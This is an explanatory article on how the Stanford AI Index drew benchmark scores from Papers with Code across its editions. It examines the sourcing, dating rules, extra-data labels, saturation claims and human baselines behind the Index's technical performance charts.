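# How the Stanford AI Index used Papers with Code leaderboards

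## How scores travelled from research papers to AI Index charts

The AI Index is an annual report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It collects figures on research, technical performance, the economy, education and policy. In several editions, many of the technical performance charts used data from Papers with Code, a free website that collected test scores from research papers until it closed in July 2025. Most people who saw those charts would never open the papers, so they had to trust whoever copied the scores into the charts.

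The Index began in 2016 as part of AI100, a Stanford study of AI planned to last a century, according to VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019). A steering committee with members from universities, companies and policy bodies oversees it. The fourth edition, the *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), lists its intended readers as policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) was the seventh edition, which makes the 2026 edition the ninth. No edition has 2020 in its title, because one came out in December 2019 and the next in March 2021.

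Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018 and ran it from their British start-up, Atlas ML. The site paired research papers with their code, and tables of scores became its other main offering. Facebook (now Meta) bought Atlas ML in late 2019. Shortly before the sale, on October 30, 2019, Stojnic spoke at a workshop that the AI Index held at Stanford for more than 150 specialists in measuring AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), an account of the workshop, names him as one of three speakers who presented work meant to help people analyse research papers posted online.

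### What one ImageNet score means

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet is the best-known benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows. In its standard form, a system is given an image and must pick the right label from 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the system's first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses.

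The highest score in the ImageNet chart of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) is 90.2% top-1 accuracy, from a team at Google Brain, for a method called Meta Pseudo Labels. That is equivalent to about 45,100 correct first guesses on the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for this test. Papers with Code had a leaderboard for ImageNet, a ranked table listing each system's name, its score and links to the paper and any code. The state of the art is the best score reported up to a given date, which was 90.2% in January 2021.

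The row also recorded whether the system had used extra training data, meaning data beyond the benchmark's own training set. Meta Pseudo Labels had used extra data, and the best system without it on the same chart scored 86.5%, nearly four points lower. The distinction matters because a company with a huge private collection of photographs can reach an accuracy that a university group cannot, however good the group's method. Stanford HAI found in its web summary of the following edition, the *2022 AI Index Report* (2022), that systems trained with extra data held the top score on nine of ten benchmarks.

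The extra-training-data label sometimes changed from one year's report to the next. The 2021 appendix lists AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the current wave of deep learning, among the systems with extra training data, while the 2022 appendix lists it among those without. Noisy Student moved the same way between 2022 and 2023. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, because a single paper can report results of both kinds, and someone has to decide which result goes on which line.

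Some charts add a human baseline, a measured human score drawn as a reference line. ImageNet's baseline is 94.9% on the top-5 measure. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that it came from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%, and describes it as a very rough baseline.

Many benchmarks have an official leaderboard, where the benchmark's makers receive or check submissions. ImageNet had a yearly competition until 2017. After that, researchers kept testing their systems on the public validation images and reporting the results in their own papers, so anyone who wanted the current record had to read those papers or rely on someone who had. Aggregators, sites that gather scores for many benchmarks from papers and other leaderboards, met this need.

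### How Papers with Code filled its tables

The Index's fullest account of Papers with Code's methods is a page in the 2021 appendix. Papers with Code probably supplied the text, since parts of it call the site's data "our data".

Papers with Code looked for new papers in seven subject categories on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post papers before or instead of journal publication. These categories included computer vision, language, machine learning and information retrieval. The site also followed large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. To match papers with software, it ran predefined searches on GitHub, the main public host for code, for project descriptions with arXiv links. It also extracted GitHub links from papers and paper links from GitHub projects. Validation tests then filtered out false matches, and users could correct errors and add anything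 missing.

All of this concerns the link between a paper and its code, but scores reached the site in other ways. Papers with Code scraped some tables from existing sources with a program, and people annotated many others by hand, mostly in computer vision and language. Users contributed a "significant portion" of the data, according to the appendix, and chose what to add based on their own preferences and interests. The validation step in the published list checks whether a paper and a code project belong together. No step in the list checks whether a score in a table matches the score in the paper, and the site relied on its annotators and users to catch those errors.

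On the same page, the site estimated that its coverage, the share of relevant published results that an aggregator records, was good for core machine learning but weaker for applications such as medicine and bioinformatics, where papers usually appear in paywalled journals. It considered its code data fairly unbiased for papers that were free to read. It made no such claim about the score tables, and could hardly have done so, since volunteers chose what to enter. Many people had a reason to keep a popular benchmark's table current, especially whoever had just beaten the record, while an obscure benchmark might have had nobody to update it.

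Even a complete and accurate table would not have solved a problem that Stojnic and two other speakers raised at the 2019 workshop. According to a summary by Mishra and colleagues, models are hard to compare, even when researchers report improvements on the same benchmark, because their data sources, pretraining, preprocessing, training and postprocessing differ. On ImageNet, for example, researchers can test on the validation images or on the test images, whose answers only the organisers hold. The system can process one crop of each picture or several, and it can be a single model or an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. For its ImageNet data, Stanford HAI used validation images, one crop and single models for papers from 2014 onwards, but kept ensemble results for the three earliest systems. Ensembles usually score higher than their members, so this choice slightly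 raises the starting point and makes the later improvement look a little smaller.

### How the Index used the site

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) links to the matching Papers with Code leaderboard under its ImageNet chart, which shows systems trained on extra data separately, as orange points. Such links are weak evidence of where each number came from. For example, the link under the chart for image generation on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, leads to a leaderboard for a different task on a different dataset, CIFAR-100.

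By 2021 the credit had moved into the source line, the short note with each chart that names its data source. For ImageNet it reads "Papers with Code, 2020; AI Index, 2021". In the appendix entry for the same chart, Stanford HAI instead describes a literature review on arXiv that picked the top result at each point in time from 2012 to November 17, 2019, but the chart runs to January 2021. The lists of papers under that description include several from 2020, so somebody updated the lists but not the description. The description was probably written for the 2019 edition, which came out a few weeks after that November date.

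That leaves about fourteen months of the ImageNet line without a written procedure. Papers with Code probably supplied the scores for those months. The source line credits the site, and nearly every paper in the 2021 lists has a link to its page there, whereas later editions link to arXiv or the publisher. The edition's acknowledgments also thank three Google researchers in connection with ImageNet, so they may have helped.

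The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) is much clearer. For ImageNet and about a dozen other benchmarks, it says in nearly the same words each time that the compilers closely reviewed papers on arXiv and compared them with the results listed on Papers with Code. The scores came from the papers, which the appendix names and links so that readers can look for the numbers. It lists thirteen papers for a decade of progress in top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Eight are listed for results without extra training data and six for results with it, and EfficientNet is in both groups.

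This procedure is better than copying a leaderboard, because a typing error on the site would not reach the chart if the person compiling the data went back to the paper. Missing papers are harder to guard against, because an arXiv search and a site that monitored arXiv were likely to miss some of the same ones. It is also unclear from the ImageNet entry what happened when the review and the site differed.

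Stanford HAI sourced other charts in the edition differently. It took the data for SQuAD 1.1, a reading-comprehension test, from Papers with Code and did not mention a review. The figures for the test's successor, SQuAD 2.0, came from the official leaderboard. The mix of sources changed from edition to edition.

Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) repeats the 2022 procedure for ImageNet almost word for word. Two years later, the source line of a robotics chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) still lists only Papers with Code. The top score on that chart was 86.8% as of January 2025.

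### The best-so-far line and the dating rule

Most of these charts show what can be called a best-so-far line. It ignores typical systems and failed attempts, and gives the state of the art at each date. In mathematical terms it is a running maximum. If paper *i* has score *s(i)* and date *d(i)*, the height of the line at time *t* is

best(*t*) = the largest *s(i)* among all papers with *d(i)* ≤ *t*.

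For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, the line uses the smallest value instead. Either way, the line can only improve or stay flat. It also depends on very few data points. Papers that don't beat the best score have no effect on it, but a single erroneous score that does beat it distorts the line until a genuine result surpasses the error.

The formula requires a date for every score. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI dated each result by the year the paper first appeared on arXiv but took the score from the most recent version. The 2021 appendix has the same rule, except that it uses the exact day instead of the year. Authors often revise papers on arXiv, sometimes more than a year later, and a revision may contain a bigger model and a better score, which the rule assigns to the original date.

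In an invented example, paper A appears in 2019 with a score of 85. Paper B appears in November 2020 with a score of 84, which is not a record. In March 2021, paper C sets a record of 87. In June 2021, a new version of paper B appears with a larger model and a score of 88.

| End of year | Best score anyone had reported | Best score under the dating rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 85 | 85 |
| 2020 | 85 | 88 |
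| 2021 | 88 | 88 |

All the progress in this example happened in 2021, but the chart would place it in 2020 and show no progress in 2021. Paper C would not appear on the line at all, even though it held the record for three months.

Taking the date from a paper's first posting and the score from its latest version can pair a date with a score that did not yet exist. Each choice is reasonable separately, since the first posting is a fair date for an idea and the latest version is the most likely to have its mistakes corrected. When revisions raise scores, though, the error always makes progress look earlier than it was. This doesn't change the final height of the line, so it doesn't affect readers who want only the current record, but it can mislead anyone who uses the chart to judge when progress sped up or slowed down.

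Meta Pseudo Labels seems to be a real case. Its arXiv identifier dates the first version to March 2020. In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI dated the paper's 90.2% score to January 2021, which broke the edition's written rule but was probably closer to when the result became public. The 2022 edition leaves the paper out of its ImageNet list, where the only 2020 paper with extra training data is a different one, on a training technique called sharpness-aware minimization. The 2023 edition includes Meta Pseudo Labels again. Stanford HAI lists four papers with extra training data for that edition, one first posted in each year from 2019 to 2022, and Meta Pseudo Labels is the one from 2020.

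The 2022 team most likely still counted the model under 2021, when another Google system, CoAtNet, scored slightly higher and set the year's best score. The 2023 team then probably applied the rule as written and moved the model to 2020. If so, the best ImageNet score for 2020 rose between the two editions without any new experiment.

Stanford HAI took the rule further for two tests of deepfake detection, which did not rely on Papers with Code. Researchers had run older detection methods on the new datasets, and Stanford HAI dated those results by the year the method was introduced, even if the test came later. One of the methods listed for FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019, comes from a 2012 paper on finding messages hidden in digital images, so its score is dated 2012, seven years before the dataset existed.

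## Which charts depended on Papers with Code, edition by edition

The Index used Papers with Code most widely in its 2022 edition, where Stanford HAI credits the site on 21 charts, compared with 6 in 2021 and 11 in 2023. These counts include every chart in the technical performance chapter whose source line lists the site, alone or with other sources. They indicate how many charts used the site, but not how much each one relied on it, because the same credit can appear on a chart taken straight from a leaderboard and on one whose compilers went back to the papers.

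### The first links, in 2019

The 2019 edition is the earliest known to have used Papers with Code, which only opened in 2018. Stanford HAI links to the site's leaderboards from the parts of the 2019 chapter on ImageNet, image generation and semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture as road, pedestrian, building and so on. In the segmentation part, the links for the datasets Cityscapes (street scenes) and PASCAL Context are labelled "Paper Links" but lead to Papers with Code.

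All of this concerned still images. For language, Stanford HAI linked to leaderboards run by the benchmarks' makers, including those for SQuAD and two collections of language-understanding tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. It also covered Omniglot, a test of learning new handwritten characters from very few examples. Omniglot had no official leaderboard, and ranked tables like those on Papers with Code would not have helped much. Brenden Lake, who created the challenge, told the Index that progress of this kind "cannot be boiled down to just a single number or a single task".

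### Six charts in 2021

In the 2021 chapter, Stanford HAI credits Papers with Code on these charts:

| Benchmark | Task | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | Naming what a photograph shows | 90.2% with extra training data, 86.5% without |
| ImageNet, top-5 | The same, with five guesses | 98.8% with, 97.9% without |
| STL-10 | Generating realistic images | 25.4 |
| Cityscapes | Labelling each pixel of a street scene | 85.1% with, 82.3% without |
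| LibriSpeech, test-clean | Transcribing clear audiobook recordings | 1.4% of words wrong |
| LibriSpeech, test-other | Transcribing lower-quality recordings | 2.6% of words wrong |

The STL-10 score is a Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistical features of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and zero would mean the two sets matched. Cityscapes uses mean intersection-over-union. For each category, such as "car", this metric divides the area that both the system and the human labeller marked as car by the area that either marked as car, then averages the results over all categories.

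Stanford HAI credits only Papers with Code for the STL-10 chart, the Cityscapes chart and both LibriSpeech charts. The appendix lists the papers behind the ImageNet scores but has no entry for any of these four charts. For them, it gives only a general description of how Papers with Code worked, so a reader who doubted the 1.4% figure for LibriSpeech would have had to look up the leaderboard and follow its links. These four charts probably relied on the site more completely than most of the charts in the much longer 2022 list.

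The 2021 Index did not choose its sources consistently, although its appendix says that it used Papers with Code "where available". Stanford HAI took its data on human pose estimation (locating a person's joints in a picture) from the leaderboard of the COCO benchmark. For SQuAD, it credited CodaLab, the platform where researchers submitted their systems. Cityscapes also had an official leaderboard, but Stanford HAI used Papers with Code for that chart.

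Stanford HAI switched to the official leaderboard for Cityscapes in 2022 and kept using it in 2023. In the first year after the switch, the top score rose from 85.1% to 86.2% with extra training data and from 82.3% to 84.3% without. The charts don't show how much of the rise came from a year of research and how much, if any, came from results that were on one leaderboard but missing from the other.

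### Twenty-one charts in 2022

Stanford HAI describes the technical chapter of the 2022 edition as expanded, and much of the expansion used Papers with Code. Eight of the 21 charts are about still images of objects, people or medical scans:

| Benchmark | Task | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | Naming what a photograph shows | 90.88% with extra training data, 87.80% without |
| ImageNet, top-5 | The same, with five guesses | 99.02% with, 97.90% without |
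| STL-10 | Generating realistic images | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generating smaller images | 2.10 |
| Leeds Sports Poses | Locating joints in pictures of athletes | 99.5% |
| Human3.6M | Locating joints in three dimensions | Average error of 18.7 mm with, 22.7 mm without |
| CVC-ClinicDB | Outlining polyps in colonoscopy images | 94.2% |
| Kvasir-SEG | Outlining polyps in other images of the gut | 92.17% |

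The other thirteen cover object detection, video, text summarisation, natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), sentiment analysis, translation, speech recognition, recommendation and Atari games. The AI Index now used the site for most of the field, having previously used it only for images and one speech dataset.

The 2022 edition changed its source lines to list arXiv alongside Papers with Code, because the compilers now checked the site against the papers. The number of charts using the site more than tripled, but each chart probably depended on it less.

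Counting charts by their source lines gives a minimum. That count leaves out the 2022 chart for SQuAD 1.1, because only the appendix credits Papers with Code for the chart's scores. Including it brings the total to 22.

### The nine-of-ten finding

These charts were the main source of the finding that systems trained with extra data led on nine of ten benchmarks. Stanford HAI described the ten as "the 10 benchmarks in this report".

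The wording is puzzling, because the edition has far more than ten benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that Stanford HAI counted only the charts that draw separate lines for systems with and without extra training data. Counting ImageNet once, there are ten:

- ImageNet
- Human3.6M
- Cityscapes
- COCO object detection
- summarising papers from arXiv
- summarising papers from PubMed, a database of medical research
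- two language pairs from WMT, a translation competition
- the two LibriSpeech test sets

Systems with extra data lead on all of them except arXiv summarisation. This list is a reconstruction that Stanford HAI did not print with the claim, but it does give nine out of ten.

Papers with Code was a source for every chart on the list except Cityscapes, so without the site's data the finding would have covered only that benchmark.

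The result seems robust, at least where the margins are clear. The gap was about three percentage points on ImageNet and nearly two on Cityscapes, and extra data cut the average error on Human3.6M by 4 mm, or about 18%. A small copying mistake would not have reversed any of these. Grouping the benchmarks differently also changes little. The result is ten out of eleven if ImageNet's two measures count separately, and seven out of eight if the two translation pairs count as one benchmark and the two LibriSpeech sets as another.

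A bigger problem is that the denominator includes only benchmarks with two lines. STL-10, CIFAR-10, Leeds Sports Poses and the two polyp datasets each have one line, so they are not among the ten, and their charts don't show whether the record holder used extra data. A benchmark can have two lines only if some teams tried extra data on it, and teams are more likely to try it where they expect it to help. Nine out of ten is therefore a fair description of the benchmarks that Stanford HAI split but not an estimate for AI benchmarks in general, although the phrase "the 10 benchmarks in this report" makes it easy to mistake for one.

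The label is also harder to apply to language benchmarks than to image benchmarks. By 2021, developers routinely trained language models on large amounts of general text before training them on a particular task. Whether that text counts as extra data for a summarisation benchmark depends on the judgement of whoever fills in the table, so the language and translation entries are weaker evidence than those for ImageNet or Cityscapes.

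Neither neighbouring edition could have supported the same headline. Only ImageNet and Cityscapes have split lines in the 2021 and 2023 chapters. Extra data was ahead on both benchmarks in both editions, but its lead on ImageNet's top-1 measure got smaller:

| Edition | With extra data | Without | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90.2% | 86.5% | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 90.88% | 87.80% | 3.1 |
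| 2023 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 2.5 |

Stanford HAI wrote in 2022 that top results "have increasingly relied on" extra training data. This can be true in the sense that more of them used it, even while the benefit on one benchmark shrinks. The benefit may have shrunk partly because the leading systems had less room to improve.

### Eleven charts in 2023

The technical chapter of the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) has eleven charts that credit the site:

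| Benchmark | Task | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | Naming what a photograph shows | 91.0% with extra training data, 88.5% without |
| MPII | Locating people's joints | 94.3% |
| Kvasir-SEG | Outlining polyps | 94.11% |
| COCO | Finding objects in photographs | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | Generating realistic images | 1.77 and 6.91 |
| VQA | Answering questions about images | 84.3% |
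| Kinetics-400, -600 and -700 | Recognising activities in video | 91.1%, 91.8% and 84.0% |
| ReClor | Answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam | 80.6% |
| arXiv and PubMed | Summarising research papers | 50.95 and 51.05 |
| SST-5 | Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 59.8% |
| MMLU | Answering questions in 57 academic subjects | 75.2% |

Part of the drop from 21 charts to 11 came from merging charts. In 2023 the compilers put CIFAR-10 and STL-10 on one chart, and arXiv and PubMed on another. Merged the same way, the 2022 charts would have numbered 19. The compilers also dropped whole subjects that had relied on the site, including translation, recommendation, Atari games and transcription on LibriSpeech. They dropped SQuAD too, because nobody had posted a new record on it.

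Another chart in the chapter compares improvement on 23 benchmarks, and its source line credits only the AI Index. Fifteen of the 23 appear in the table above, so Papers with Code was a source for about two-thirds of them. Of the other eight, six came from official leaderboards or tests and two from reviews of papers alone. The Index used the chart as evidence that the room for improvement on benchmarks was shrinking.

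The Visual Question Answering (VQA) chart changed sources in the opposite direction from Cityscapes. The VQA team supplied the data directly to Stanford HAI for the 2021 edition, but the 2023 edition took scores from papers and Papers with Code. It still took the human baseline of 80.78% from the official challenge. The 2023 edition was also the first in which the chart showed AI ahead of people, with a top score of 84.3%, up from 79.8% in the 2022 edition.

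The improvement was probably real. The 84.3% belonged to PaLI, a Google model, and a table elsewhere in the same chapter gives 84.0% for BEiT-3, a Microsoft model. Two companies reported nearly the same score, so a mistaken leaderboard entry is an unlikely explanation. The exact size of the jump is less certain, because the 2023 chart uses one part of the dataset, test-dev, and a system's score can vary slightly between parts.

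With MMLU, the AI Index began using Papers with Code to assess general-purpose language models, which soon became the main subject of AI benchmarking. The 2023 chapter has no charts for MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, or for HumanEval, a coding test. The earlier editions didn't track them through Papers with Code either, so any use of the site for mathematics or coding began no earlier than the 2024 edition.

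Papers with Code was still a source for the 2025 edition, and was the only source credited for the robotics chart. The 2026 edition was the first to appear after the site closed, so any new scores had to come from elsewhere.

### Charts with official sources

The face recognition charts never depended on Papers with Code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' algorithms on its own collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. The main measure is how often an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, with the rate of false matches held fixed. These results are much easier to compare than scores from separate papers.

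On visa photographs, the lowest failure rate fell from 0.25% in the 2021 edition to 0.13% in 2022 and 0.06% in 2023. On WILD, a set of photographs from the web, it rose from 2.93% to 2.97% and stayed there. The best result so far can't get worse, so either NIST revised its results or the chart doesn't keep every earlier record. Stanford HAI notes in the 2021 appendix that some WILD photographs are labeled with the wrong identity, and that developers may already have collected the same pictures from the web. NIST knew about the problem and planned to retire the set.

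MLPerf, a competition run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how quickly computer systems can train a model to a set standard. Each entry lists its hardware and software and links to its code. For ImageNet, the best time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, when the fastest system used 4,096 specialised chips. Because MLPerf publishes every entry, Stanford HAI could also chart the spread of training times, which had narrowed. The charts built from papers track only the best result so far and do not show a spread.

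The leaderboard run by SuperGLUE's makers combines each system's results on a fixed set of tasks into one score, and the human baseline of 89.8 covers the same tasks. The AI Index took the top scores of 90.3 in 2021 and 91.3 in 2023 from that leaderboard, so it didn't have to work out from a paper which version of the test had been used.

Official leaderboards miss any system whose developers publish a score without submitting it, and they need someone to keep running them. DAWNBench, a Stanford project that tracked the time and cost of training on ImageNet, was already due to move to MLPerf when the 2019 edition came out. MLPerf's latest training time was 88 seconds, but its target was top-1 accuracy, while DAWNBench's was top-5. Stanford HAI left the new result off the 2019 chart but used it in the text as the end point of a fall from about three hours.

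## How the Index showed benchmarks reaching their limits

From 2021 onwards, the AI Index warned that AI systems were outgrowing its benchmarks. A benchmark reaches saturation when the top scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse. The Index could show this with a line tracking the best score to date, which flattens near the maximum, and with a human baseline, which gives readers a familiar reference point. It could also compare the latest year's gain with the gain since the benchmark's launch to show whether progress had slowed. The compilers could also replace an old benchmark with a harder one, and by 2024 they were doing so on a large scale.

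### Early warnings in 2021 and 2022

In the 2021 chapter, Stanford HAI wrote that performance in computer vision was "starting to flatten" on some of the largest benchmarks and that researchers needed to agree on harder ones. Language researchers had already built a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE, because GLUE had become too easy, and systems soon reached human level on SuperGLUE too.

The chapter also described three harder variants of ImageNet. The first contains photographs that current systems persistently get wrong, the second contains ordinary photographs altered with 75 kinds of visual corruption, such as fog, and the third contains 30,000 illustrations. Stanford HAI planned to wait a couple of years until there were enough results to chart. None of the three has its own section in the chapters from 2023 to 2026.

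By the 2022 edition, the best scores on two benchmarks were close to the maximum. The best top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 99.02%, and the best system on Leeds Sports Poses located 99.5% of joints correctly. Stanford HAI called the slowdown on ImageNet "perhaps unsurprising", since a system that is right 98 or 99 times out of 100 has little room to improve.

The compilers used similar language about a different problem, slowing progress on benchmarks where systems still had plenty of room to improve. ActivityNet includes a task in which systems must find when an activity happens in a video and name it. Yearly gains on this task had become "increasingly small" even though the top score was only 44.7%. In Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), systems must answer a question about a film scene and give the reason for their answer. Progress there was "increasingly marginal" at a score of 72, against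 a human score of 85, and Stanford HAI suggested that researchers might need new techniques.

### The 2023 saturation highlight

In 2023, the AI Index made "performance saturation on traditional benchmarks" the second of the whole report's main findings. A page in the technical chapter, headed "Benchmark Saturation", gave the evidence from 23 benchmarks:

- **Still images:** ImageNet top-1, NIST face recognition, Celeb-DF (detecting deepfakes), MPII, Cityscapes, Kvasir-SEG, STL-10, CIFAR-10, VQA, COCO and VCR
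- **Video:** Kinetics-400, Kinetics-600 and Kinetics-700
- **Language:** SuperGLUE, ReClor, arXiv and PubMed summarisation, aNLI (judging the most plausible explanation of an event), SST-5 and MMLU
- **Speech:** VoxCeleb (recognising who is speaking)
- **Game playing:** Procgen

For each benchmark, the compilers calculated the relative change in the top score over the last year and since launch:

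relative change = (new score − old score) ÷ old score × 100.

The median improvement across the 23 benchmarks was 4% in the last year and 42.4% since each benchmark's launch. On 16 of them, the last year's improvement was below 5%.

The gap between 4% and 42.4% looks dramatic partly because the larger figure covers several years. The typical line in the chapter starts in about 2017, and 42.4% over five years is roughly 7% a year, compounded. By this rough estimate, progress had slowed by a little under half.

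Leaving out the two versions of SQuAD made the evidence for saturation look weaker than it was, because they showed no improvement, and including them could only have lowered the median or left it unchanged.

The AI Index also said that benchmarks were saturating faster than before. Testing this claim would require measuring how long older and newer benchmarks took to saturate after launch, which the chart doesn't do.

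The Index warns in a footnote against comparing improvements across benchmarks, because each is scored differently. On VoxCeleb, for example, the lowest error rate fell from about 0.42% to 0.14%, an improvement of 67%. Expressed as success rates, the same results would be 99.58% and 99.86%, an improvement of 0.28%. A benchmark could therefore look saturated or rapidly improving on this chart depending on whether its makers measured successes or errors.

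### One ImageNet gain, measured three ways

The best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 90.88% in the 2022 edition to 91.0% in the 2023 edition. There are at least three ways to describe this:

- **Percentage points:** 91.0 − 90.88 = 0.12
- **Relative gain in accuracy:** 0.12 ÷ 90.88 = 0.13%
- **Cut in errors:** the error rate fell from 9.12% to 9.00%, and 0.12 ÷ 9.12 = 1.3%

All three measures correspond to 60 more correct answers on the usual 50,000 images. The cut in errors sounds ten times as large as the relative gain, but the AI Index was right to call the year's progress "very marginal" by any of them.

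The choice matters more over longer periods. The table compares that year with the decade since 2012 and with the year after the saturation highlight. For the later year, Stanford HAI reported a relative gain of 1.54%, which implies a new record of about 92.4%.

| Measure | 90.88% to 91.0% | 63.3% to 91.0% (decade) | 91.0% to 92.4% (following year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.12 | 27.7 | 1.4 |
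| Relative gain | 0.13% | 44% | 1.54% |
| Cut in errors | 1.3% | 75% | 16% |

Near the top of a benchmark, the reduction in errors is usually the most useful measure of progress. A system that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy scores only about 1% higher but makes half as many mistakes. This measure is less useful if many of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the answer key.

The table also shows why it is risky to judge a benchmark by one year's change. ImageNet accuracy had barely risen when the compilers wrote the highlight, but it rose about twelve times as much the following year. Even in the slow year, the record without extra training data rose from 87.8% to 88.5%, which cut errors by nearly 6%.

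### What the 2024 edition dropped

Stanford HAI listed 15 benchmarks from the 2023 edition that it had dropped in 2024, and named four more in a footnote. All 19 had been among the 23 benchmarks in the highlight on saturation. Of those 23, only MMLU and VCR kept their own sections.

Twelve of the 15 benchmarks have "NA" in the column for improvement since 2022, meaning the compilers had noted none. The other three are ImageNet, Kvasir-SEG (a gain of 1.90%) and Cityscapes (0.23%). To explain the stagnation, Stanford HAI suggested that AI capabilities might have levelled off or that researchers might have turned to harder problems. According to a footnote, scores can also stall because a problem is hard, but the discussion is mainly about benchmarks with near-perfect scores.

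Several of the dropped benchmarks don't fit that description. The top score was 59.8% on SST-5 and about 51 out of 100 on the two summarisation benchmarks. Celeb-DF, one of the four benchmarks in the footnote, was at 78 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect result scores 100. The footnote lists saturation, a lack of new records and loss of interest as possible reasons for dropping those four, but doesn't specify which reason applied to each.

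A chart of yearly gains in the same edition is also easy to misread. Its lines end with labels of 0.11% for SuperGLUE, 1.84% for VQA and 4.47% for Kinetics-400, although the table of dropped benchmarks lists no improvement for any of them. The labels probably show gains from 2022, since COCO's label of 3.02% equals the relative gain between its scores in the 2022 and 2023 editions.

### Why a line goes flat

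A flat best-so-far line means only that the compilers found no better score. The line can be flat for at least five reasons, and more than one can apply to the same benchmark.

The simplest is a true ceiling, as on Leeds Sports Poses, where the best system could gain at most another half a percentage point.

Faulty labels can lower a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the benchmark's answers are wrong, a system that gives only correct answers will score about 95%, and a system that scores higher may have learned the errors. NIST's partly mislabelled WILD photographs are a likely example, since the failure rate on them stopped falling while the rate on visa photographs continued to fall.

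Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives much more attention to faulty questions. It cites work by Truong and colleagues, who used patterns in systems' answers to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. The report gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. However, the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the 42% applies only to the 50 most suspicious GSM8K questions, not to the whole set.

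A hard problem can also hold scores down for a while. Progress on VCR looked slow in 2022, but the top score rose from 72.0 to 75.6 in the next edition, so scores had not reached a ceiling.

A benchmark's line may stay flat because researchers have lost interest and stopped testing the newest systems on it, even if those systems would do much better.

Finally, a new record may never reach the chart. This was a particular risk for benchmarks that depended on Papers with Code. Readers can't tell from the "NA" entries in the 2024 table whether a record is missing or there was no progress.

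### The summarisation plateau

Summarisation is the hardest case to interpret. In 2022, Stanford HAI wrote that progress on summarising arXiv papers "seems to be plateauing". The top score was 47.15 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a system's summary shares with one written by a person. The scale runs to 100, so more than half the range appeared to be left.

No system should be expected to score close to 100, because full marks require matching the words of one particular summary, and two people can write good summaries of the same paper with many different words. The chart has no human baseline to suggest what the highest realistic score might be.

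In the next edition, the top score rose from 47.15 to 50.95, a relative gain of 8%, and the score for PubMed papers rose from 48.25 to 51.05. AdaPool, from Salesforce Research, set both records. Even so, both benchmarks appeared on the 2023 saturation chart, and the compilers dropped them a year later after finding no further improvement.

That second plateau may have lasted much longer than the first. A leaderboard on HyperAI, a website with tables of benchmark results, still listed 50.95 as the best score for arXiv in December 2025. This is weak evidence that summarisation stopped improving, because the table may be missing newer results and researchers had also begun to test general-purpose language models in other ways. The plateau most likely reflects both a limited measure and falling interest, and possibly missing records.

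### How much a human baseline can show

The human baseline for ImageNet comes from one Stanford graduate student, who made about 77 mistakes on 1,500 images. With a different random set of 1,500 images, the student's error rate could easily have been about one percentage point higher or lower by chance. Differences between people would add more uncertainty, but a test of one person can't show how much.

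Stanford HAI warned readers in 2021 that the baseline was rough, but the 2022 chart gives it as 94.90% with no warning beside it.

From 2024, the Index also used a chart that shows top scores as a percentage of the human baseline. The top ImageNet score of 99.02% becomes 104% on this scale, and a perfect score would be only 105%. The ImageNet line therefore has to flatten just above the human level, even if systems become much better than people on harder images.

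The reported dates for when AI passed the human baseline also changed between editions. Stanford HAI wrote in 2024 that AI had passed it in visual reasoning in 2020 and in natural language inference in 2021. But the 2022 edition showed AI still behind on both benchmarks at the end of 2021, and in 2023 the AI Index dated the inference result to 2022.

Changing the human baseline can even change whether a system beats it. MMMU tests college-level questions that combine text and images. In 2025, Stanford HAI compared the best system with a human score of 82.6%. In 2026, it used 88.6%, the score of the best human expert. The leading system scored 88.2% that year, just below the new baseline but more than five points above the old one.

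### Harder tests filled up faster

The 2024 edition introduced 18 new benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval (a coding test) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). A year later, Stanford HAI described GSM8K and HumanEval as saturated. It reported that the share of coding problems solved on SWE-bench, another of the 18, had risen from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

The 2025 edition reported results on still harder tests. The best system scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and AI solved only 2% of the very difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath. In 2026, Stanford HAI reported a score of 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and wrote that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Elsewhere in the same chapter, it wrote that harder tests stay useful for "only a few years".

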